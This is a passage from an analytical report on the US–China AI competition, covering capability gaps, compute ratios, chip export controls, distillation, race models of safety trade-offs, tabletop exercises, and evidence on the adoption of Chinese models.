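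K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while K3 turned none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it. According to the House chairmen, Chinese developers matched Mythos Preview only two months later.

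| Chinese model or period | Estimated gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI index |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 2 months | DeepSeek's chosen tests |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI tests |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI tests, overall |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months | CAISI tests, hacking only |
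| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Perhaps 3 to 5 months | Lambert's judgement in Interconnects |

China Daily's figure of 3 per cent in October 2026 suggests that the gap was still closing. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen it to as much as nine months. Both could be right, because Ahmed's figure is for a possible future gap. That same week, Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4. By the company's own account, a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

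### Counting chips

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models, though estimates of the compute lead compare different things. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Both are much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance, so this ratio overstates the gap between the biggest American and Chinese spenders.

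*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an essay published by the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1 for the two countries as a whole, but only about 3.5 to 1 between one leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. The second ratio is presumably smaller because the United States divides its total among more large laboratories and cloud companies. If the Chinese government pooled its companies' chips in one project, a comparison between single laboratories would look quite different.

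The estimate of 11 to 1 appears in Anthropic's paper on 2028, which attributes it only to "one study". It is a projection of the ratio if Washington tightened its restrictions, so it doesn't contradict Parrack's figure for 2026.

Anthropic also cites an analysis of the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips. Measured by total processing performance, Huawei would make 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That ratio could halve even if Huawei's output grew, for example if Huawei doubled its production while Nvidia quadrupled its own. The projection relies on company plans, which either firm could miss or beat, and the measure leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how useful a chip is.

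Four per cent is a ratio of 25 to 1, far more lopsided than 9 to 1. But it compares one year's output from Huawei and Nvidia. Chinese developers also use chips from other Chinese makers and Nvidia chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and American laboratories also use chips designed by Google and Amazon. The ratio between the two chipmakers is therefore a poor measure of the ratio between the two countries, though it does suggest how far China would fall behind if it had only its own chips.

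### How Chinese developers stay close

Chinese laboratories may have more chips than official sales suggest, may be copying American models, or may be making better use of what they have. There is evidence for all three explanations, but it varies in quality.

Some of the chips are smuggled. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Anthropic cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. The charges are allegations, and known cases are a poor guide to how much smuggling goes undetected. The $10 billion estimate for restricted chips in Chinese hands suggests that the trade is large. Outsiders can't see which laboratories have the chips or whether the chips work together as a training cluster, so nobody knows by how many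 months smuggling narrows the gap.

Renting chips was simpler, because American law covered their sale but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) notes that The New York Times named Speedmatrix as one operator running Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. Large data centres are hard to hide, so renting is the better-documented source of chips. But the contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rented compute is used to train new models and how much to answer customers' questions.

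The best-known numbers on distillation come from Anthropic, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. It counted 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) from Claude this way, which is enough to matter, since about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's count without its logs, and Anthropic can't see which answers a Chinese laboratory used for training or how much they improved the result.

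In experiments with distillation, a model with 32 billion parameters that learned from R1's answers solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned the same way solved only 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI concludes from this and other patchy evidence that distillation might let a laboratory use several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The laboratory still has to run its own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the laboratory had put less effort into training K3 to hack.

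Chinese researchers have also made advances of their own. DeepSeek devised a way to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took a tenth of the training compute of o1, the OpenAI model it resembled, although the o1 figure is a guess. Outsiders can check this explanation most easily, because DeepSeek published its methods and anyone can run its models. Publication also limits DeepSeek's advantage, because American laboratories can apply the same methods on ten times as many chips.

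Copying ideas also works in the other direction, and is usually legal. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. These delays are close to the measured gap between China and the United States, as one would expect if Chinese laboratories mostly follow American breakthroughs.

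A rough calculation shows how distillation could reduce a tenfold disadvantage in compute to a gap of months. If algorithms get three times more efficient every year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, a laboratory with a tenth of the compute would need about 25 months to catch up through better algorithms alone. If distillation made its compute go five times further, its disadvantage would be only twofold, and it would need between seven and eight months. Five is just one value that fits Epoch AI's "several", and if distillation saved only a factor of three, the gap would be 13 months. The calculation leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which would shorten the gap further.

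Epoch AI expects the gap in models to last for the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres faster than Chinese companies can get chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested that the gap may be widening. A Chinese executive who wants more chips has a reason to say this, just as an American one does, but Tang also has shareholders who would prefer to hear that the gap is narrowing.

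### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told exporters that they still needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies, even outside China (BIS 2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others. On 15 November, BIS announced a rule to stop this, which took effect four days later.

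The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where Washington sees a risk that they will end up in China. American-owned data centres in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

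A week later, The Business Times cited anonymous sources on what the rule might do. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on better American defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

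Z.ai's delay is some evidence that distillation mattered to it, since its work slowed when copying became harder. Moonshot's delay is a forecast, and it depends on a complete loss of access that may not happen. The rule appears to have affected the market, as Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip also fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though rental prices can fall for many reasons.

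Doubling the time between releases would less than double the average gap. Suppose each new Kimi model arrives four months behind the American frontier. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its best model is four months behind on the day it comes out and ten months behind just before its replacement, or seven on average. If it releases one every 12 months, the average is ten. The gap would grow further if Moonshot also lacked the compute to make each model as good as before.

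### What the scores and ratios leave out

A test score measures one model under favorable conditions. The simulated company network in the Kimi K3 study had no defenders, and the test did not penalize K3 for setting off alarms. CAISI and its British counterpart switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Real hackers would face defenders and would have to get past those safeguards unless they used an open model.

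Compute ratios show roughly how much AI each country could run, but not what it uses that AI for. The same chips could be used to plan military logistics or recommend videos, and no published estimate divides either country's total compute between such uses. Scores and compute ratios also don't show whether factories and armies have reorganised to use AI. In the earlier worked example, differences in that reorganisation could cancel out a six-month lead.

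The same gap in months would also represent more progress if AI research sped up as Aschenbrenner expects. At ten times the recent pace, seven months would equal about 80 points on Epoch AI's index instead of 8. Eighty points is more than three times the difference between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.

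## Calculations, race models and tabletop exercises

The value of a nine-to-one lead in compute depends on what a country can do with it. Parrack tried to calculate that value in October 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for pacing. Parrack argues that the United States can slow frontier research, and risk a lead of only a few months, if it keeps putting AI to use. Its larger advantage, on this argument, is a lead of several years in compute, which would remain even if Chinese models became just as good.

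### From compute to research speed

A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once and, as AI takes over research tasks, run more automated researchers. Doubling the chips doesn't double the speed of research, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally capable.

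Those two numbers imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, since √3.5 is about 1.87. By that rule, a laboratory needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, and halving its research compute slows it by only about 30 per cent. The American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's pace with 29 per cent of the compute it is assumed to have. Parrack also suggests devoting twice as much compute to research as China does, which by the same rule would make American research about 1.4 times as fast and leave the rest of the compute for safety and security.

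The result is sensitive to the assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If speed rose with compute to the power of 0.3, the United States' 3.5-fold compute advantage would make its research 1.5 times as fast as China's. At a power of 0.7, it would be 2.4 times as fast. Any positive power would put the United States ahead, because the calculation assumes that the side with more compute does faster research.

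The rule doesn't fit the recent past very well. If two laboratories start level and one works 1.9 times as fast, the slower one takes a year to get where the faster one was after 6.3 months. It falls another 5.7 months behind each year, which adds up to about 17 months after three years. Yet on Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. The American edge in compute may have been smaller in those years, and AI did less of the research. The rule also describes laboratories that work alone, but Chinese laboratories have had American models to copy.

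### Nine times the workers, or seventeen

Parrack's other calculation concerns deployment, meaning the compute left over to run AI for users. With equally good models, nine times the compute would run about nine times as many AI workers. Parrack calls nine "something of a floor" and reaches 17 by supposing that China puts half its compute into research and the United States matches it:

- China has 1 unit, spends 0.5 on research and deploys 0.5.
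- The United States has 9 units, spends 0.5 on research and deploys 8.5.
- 8.5 ÷ 0.5 = 17.

The ratio nearly doubles because China has halved its deployment. American deployment also falls, from 9 units to 8.5. If China used only a fifth of its compute for research, American deployment would be 8.8 units and Chinese deployment 0.8, a ratio of 11 to 1.

Parrack writes that "each" American frontier laboratory could match China's research with a small fraction of its own compute. If each one matches a single Chinese counterpart, and the two countries have equal numbers of laboratories, American research still uses 0.5 units in total and the ratio is still 17. If a Chinese laboratory uses half its compute for research, an American one with 3.5 times as much compute would need a seventh of its own to match that research. But if each American laboratory separately matches all of China's research,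 *n* laboratories use 0.5*n* units in total and the ratio becomes 18 − *n*.

| American laboratories that each match all Chinese research | American research | American deployment | Ratio to Chinese deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 17 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 15 to 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 13 to 1 |

On that reading, a laboratory that owned a tenth of American compute would have 0.9 units and would need 56 per cent of them, which isn't a small fraction either.

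The starting ratio matters more than the number of laboratories. A chart in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives the United States 77 per cent of compute and China 12 per cent. That ratio of 6.4 to 1 would reduce the 17 to about 12. The American lead in deployment is large on any of these figures.

The benefits of such a lead are less clear. Parrack credits the idea to the researcher Lennart Heim, who compares compute to production lines in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. A manufacturer with fewer lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many or serve as many markets. This is a good argument about capacity. Parrack goes further and says that the United States could set several AI defenders against every AI attacker China fields, which treats attack and defence as equal work. An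 attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to cover every hospital and water company, and someone at each has to install the fix. So having nine times the compute, and therefore nine times as many AI workers, wouldn't guarantee that the United States is safe from Chinese hackers.

### Three ways the argument could fail

Parrack considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. The 3.5-fold edge is over a single Chinese laboratory. If two equal laboratories merged, the edge would shrink to 1.75 and American research would be only 1.3 times as fast. If four merged, the Chinese project would be slightly faster. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that concentrated compute matters, not national totals. It estimates that China has enough chips to match an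 American training run on about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep up as clusters grow to between 300,000 and 500,000. But it also projects that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue.

If China pooled its compute and moved four-fifths of it into research, it would have 0.2 units left for everything else. A United States that matched that effort would have 8.2, or 41 times as much. Beijing would be giving up AI in factories and offices, which Chan told Congress its policymakers care about most, for a chance at the frontier. That would be reasonable only if recursive self-improvement were strong enough to make up for the loss quickly.

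Another objection is that export controls might fail during an American slowdown. If Chinese compute doubled every year relative to American compute, American laboratories' 3.5-fold edge would last less than two years and the ninefold national edge a little over three. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that the American edge will shrink more slowly. It considers 2027 and 2028 the crucial years, and expects that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up then and that China will still rely partly on smuggling. These estimates support a slowdown of a year or two better than a long one.

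The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. To slow down safely, a government has to know how far ahead it is and how slowing down would change the gap. In April 2026, estimates of how far a single Chinese model trailed ranged from two to eight months. To work out how the gap would change, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and spying. A slower American frontier would also slow the Chinese laboratories if most of their progress comes from American models, but not if most of it is home-grown. Nobody has measured this split, which affects the calculation more than the square root does.

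Parrack offers two reasons to think that pacing gives up less than it seems. First, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose no time overall. Second, a lead in models matters little if China can steal them, and American laboratories are not on course to prevent that. Both points are fair, though the first rests mainly on one company's setbacks over one summer.

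### What particular slowdowns would cost

Researchers at the AI Futures Project have simulated specific proposals. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives results for two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Proposal | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
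| Wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The second milestone is delayed more than the first, presumably because the wait applies to every generation of models. A third proposal, postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the simulation slightly understates the delay. All the figures are medians from wide distributions. The figure for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

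A two-month delay is much shorter than a seven-month capability gap, but Lifland objects that two months is too little time. Lifland thinks making the risk of losing control of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. Parrack and Lifland therefore disagree more about how much time safety research needs than about the arithmetic.

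A stronger measure would use up more of the lead. In Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), an example laboratory cuts the share of its compute that goes to improving capabilities from 64 per cent to 19 and gives most of the difference to customers. If a Chinese counterpart kept using 64 per cent of its compute this way, the 3.4-fold cut would almost exactly cancel the 3.5-fold edge in Parrack's calculation, and the two would do research at about the same speed. With a cap of 15 per cent, the Chinese laboratory would be about a tenth faster. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and they want governments to use the year to work on something more durable. On these figures, the United States could adopt the cap and stay ahead if it starts the year with a lead and protects its models from theft, but its research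 edge would no longer add to that lead.

### A race in equations

None of these calculations includes how each side reacts to the other. If China speeds up because it sees America as a threat, or an American company cuts corners because a Chinese one is close behind, the results change. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of that problem.

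In one race model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

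The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and taking the win from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that event it has made disaster slightly more likely. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, that is, when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. So

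s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1, two teams and maximum enmity, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If enmity between two teams falls to one half, the danger disappears.

When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses

s = x / (e(n − 1) + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they have the most ground to make up.

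When everybody knows everybody's capability, only the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up matters. To draw level, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by Δ. The leader therefore picks the highest safety at which this isn't worth the runner-up's while:

s = Δ / e

A leader with a margin of 0.5 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the margin is only 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

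Putting numbers into the three solutions gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The link between enmity and risk follows from the model's assumptions that safety slows teams down and that winning is worth more to bitter rivals. It is less obvious that risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, or that letting everyone see everyone's capability can be either safer or more dangerous than letting each team know only its own. The last two rows also show, surprisingly, that going from two teams to five lowers the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners and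 each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

These findings are about the model, and the percentages are not forecasts for the United States and China. The model assumes the same enmity between all teams, so two Californian companies fear each other as much as either fears Beijing. It also assumes that the race happens once and that nobody can drop out, steal the leader's work or sign a treaty. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, a reader questions the premise that safety only slows a team down, since an AI may need some safety to work in the real world at all. OpenAI's lost weeks are a small piece of evidence for that reader's point.

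The model still helps explain the effects of fearing Chinese dominance. In its terms, that fear is a high level of enmity, *e*, which the model takes as given. If Americans overrate how bad a Chinese success would be, they accept a greater chance of disaster than they would if they judged it correctly. If their fear is justified, the extra risk may be worth taking. The equation for the leader's safety gives a reason for export controls, because a bigger margin lets the leader be more careful, and for diplomacy, because less enmity has the same effect. Controls that widened the margin by a tenth but raised enmity by a fifth would leave the leader less safe.

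Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the closer the race looks, the less willing a cautious government should be to continue it, because near parity each country has to take seriously the chance of losing and being dominated for good. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a close rival makes the leader more reckless. They differ because Lawfare's countries can stop racing, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can only choose how safely to race. Real governments can stop, but neither will want to stop alone. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying what each side does.

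### Tabletop exercises

Equations also leave out confusion, pride and bad information, which people bring to a tabletop exercise. The organisers tell the players the result of each move. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that American policymakers hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks.

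The same CNAS study divides the contest into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, or both do. Such a game might start in the second phase, when an American decision to intervene would come most naturally. But CNAS warns that the phases may blur, because the arrival of AGI might be neither sudden nor visible from outside. An organiser who tells the American team that China is three months away from AGI removes what may be the hardest part of the real decision. A more realistic game would give the players conflicting intelligence reports and let them argue about whether there was anything to stop.

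The organisers also decide what AGI can do. CNAS argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance, because a country would have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which could sometimes be unworkable. If the organisers instead make it a rule that the first country to build AGI wins, players will probably consider sabotage or war, but that isn't evidence that the rule is true. Similarly, if a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre succeeds in the exercise, that isn't evidence that a real one would, because an umpire or a dice roll decides the result.

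The players' decisions under those rules provide some evidence. Experienced officials might refuse to act on a warning that the organisers thought was clear, mistake a defensive move for an attack, or discover that no agency had the authority to do what they wanted. A single group's result may only reflect who took part. If several groups had the same problem under different assumptions about AGI, a government would have reason to fix it, whichever assumption turned out to be right.

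## Records of who uses Chinese AI, at home and abroad

Real decisions about Chinese AI are better evidence than simulated ones, and there were many by late 2026. Companies had chosen which models to run, and governments whose data centres to buy and whose agreements to sign. If AI is making China richer and more influential, these choices should reflect it.

### Adoption inside China

"AI Plus" is the Chinese government's programme for putting AI into factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and public services. In December 2026 the state news agency Xinhua reported that AI had passed a "penetration rate" of 80 per cent in China's key industries (*China Focus*, 2026). The figure came from the country's main planning agency. The article doesn't define penetration, so the figure might count both a steelworks that runs its furnaces with AI and one where a clerk drafts emails with a chatbot.

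An AI penetration rate can vary widely depending on what counts as use. When the European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, 71 per cent used AI at least a little, but only 7 per cent used it significantly, according to *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations.

AI Plus has also set up more than 30 pilot bases, where companies can try out AI more cheaply than on their own. One in Jinan, for industrial software, plans 20 demonstration projects. Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic institute, told Xinhua that many earlier applications never got beyond the sample stage, and warned schools, hospitals and public bodies against rushing to follow the trend. Since state media chose to publish this warning, it seems that some of the adoption in the official count is probably for show.

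Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026) cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 81 per cent of Chinese companies had deployed AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) in their IT departments, against 69 per cent of companies worldwide. The difference modestly favours China, but the article gives no separate figure for American companies. It also cites a survey in which 97.5 per cent of Chinese professionals used AI every week. An online recruitment site helped to run that survey, so it probably reached people who are unusually comfortable with software. The official count in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) puts users at just over half the population, and most of them use AI to answer questions.

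Generative AI use isn't especially widespread in the United States either. Microsoft ranked the country 24th in the world by the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025, well behind Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

### Cloud computing, investment and robots

But if Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at about half the American rate, as Ding's figure indicates, they may be slow to adopt AI too. Ding told American senators in 2023 that China's adoption rates for cloud computing and industrial software, which belong in a similar category to AI, "lag far behind", as Delaney reported in the South China Morning Post. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding also cites regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled workers.

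Cloud adoption is a reasonable proxy because moving to the cloud forces a company to organise its data and standardise its work, and AI needs both. ChinaTalk traces China's lag partly to low spending on IT, which a 2014 McKinsey report put at 2 per cent of revenue, half the global average. But that figure is 12 years old, and a company can now run an open-weight model on its own servers without renting a cloud service. Ding and KPMG could also both be right, since Chinese companies may be quick to install an AI agent but slow to reorganise around it, and the reorganising matters more for economic power.

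Private investment in AI is much higher in the United States than in China. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford figures that CFR cites. Chan (2026) told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of $160 billion for each American company. These figures leave out the Chinese state, which spent an estimated $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together. Even if a third of that went to AI, it would add about $30 billion a year, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

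Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no frontier AI, so the count mainly reflects how much China manufactures. But it also shows where smarter robots would find customers and suppliers. Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 in 2025 and that Chinese carmakers are still experimenting with them on assembly lines. Chan says the American companies Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving cars.

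| Indicator | Figures | Favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with AI agents in IT | 81% in China, 69% worldwide | China, slightly | No American figure; says nothing about depth of use |
| Cloud computing | Chinese adoption about half the American rate | United States | Measures an earlier technology |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $9.3 billion in China, $109 billion in the US | United States | Leaves out state spending |
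| New industrial robots, 2024 | About 295,000 in China, 34,000 in the US | China | Most don't use frontier AI |

How much AI use adds to national power depends on how productive it makes people. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. At that rate, adopting AI twice as fast as a rival would hardly matter. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, which would compound to nearly 20 per cent in a decade. If so, a country that adopted AI several years earlier would gain a good deal. Both estimates concern models much weaker than those of late 2026.

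### Downloads

People usually measure the spread of Chinese AI abroad by downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there for *The ATOM Report*. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

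Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, so a company whose automated tests fetch a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that fetches it once and serves a million customers from its own copy adds one. Models small enough to run on modest hardware make up about three quarters of all downloads, and six small Qwen models had as many downloads in February 2026 as six rival developers combined. When Lambert and Brand compared downloads only among models of similar size, two large American models, from OpenAI and Nvidia, reached 17 to 20 times the download benchmark for their class, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell short of it.

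The House chairmen say Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of a year's downloads, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In Lambert and Brand's data, the Chinese share for the year to March 2026 works out at 62 per cent. The two periods differ, but the gap is more likely because Lambert and Brand count only prominent language models, leaving out image generators and many other kinds of model.

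Adapting a model takes more commitment than downloading it. Chinese models were the basis for 10 per cent of new adaptations on Hugging Face in November 2023 and 70 per cent in February 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at research papers that relied on a single family of models, and found Qwen in 22 per cent of them, Google's open model in 1.9 per cent and OpenAI's in 0.7 per cent. Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of the open-weight choices but only about 27 per cent of all choices, because more than half of the papers used closed models.

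### Tokens and dollars

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies and counts the tokens they process. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Of the nine most-used models, the six Chinese ones processed 111 trillion and the three American ones processed 19 trillion. The remaining models processed about 80 trillion, so Chinese models would still lead by 111 trillion to 99 trillion even if all the remaining ones were American.

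One cheap DeepSeek model, which processed 65 trillion tokens, accounts for much of that lead. So do agents, which reread their instructions and files at every step. In October, the average request carried 86,200 tokens if it came from an agent and about 3,500 if it came from a human user, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Agents sent 79 per cent of the tokens in November but made 21 per cent of the requests. A developer who leaves a coding agent running overnight can therefore use more tokens than many people asking questions.

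Open-weight models handled 78 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens by late November, but closed models accounted for nearly three quarters of spending. On average, a token from a closed model therefore cost roughly ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. Seven Chinese companies accounted for 83 per cent of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). If that share held in late November, Chinese open models processed about 65 per cent of the platform's tokens but brought in at most about a quarter of the revenue.

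Chinese developers don't receive all of that quarter. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and several companies often serve the same one, so a customer who uses DeepSeek through OpenRouter may be paying an American host. Customers also pay more for American models when the work is hard. In writing software, the largest category, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22 per cent of spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro for 10 per cent, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), an article on a Chinese state website.

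OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its figures exclude requests sent directly to a developer, through the big cloud companies or through apps such as ChatGPT, which is how most people use American models. They also exclude Chinese models that companies run on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and care about price, so they are the most likely to choose a cheap Chinese model.

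### American companies that run Chinese models

The House chairmen's report of 20 November has the best evidence of how companies use these models after downloading them. Its investigators spent seven months on the question and obtained documents and briefings from three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on American servers, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot.

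Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. So American companies can use Chinese AI extensively without paying China or sending it data, and without that use appearing in trade statistics. Anysphere's customers didn't know they were using a Chinese model until an outside developer worked it out. The chairmen chose the three companies as illustrations, so their report can't show how common such use is.

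How much power this gives Beijing depends on how hard it would be for users to stop using Chinese models. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Switching models is much easier than removing Huawei's equipment from rural telephone masts.

The chairmen's case is stronger for future models. They write that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models (House Homeland Security Committee). A company that lost access would keep its old model but fall behind competitors with newer ones. It might not find an American replacement at the same price, because in the ranking the chairmen used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind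 six Chinese ones. This dependence is real, but a few good American open models would end most of it, and the chairmen recommend building them.

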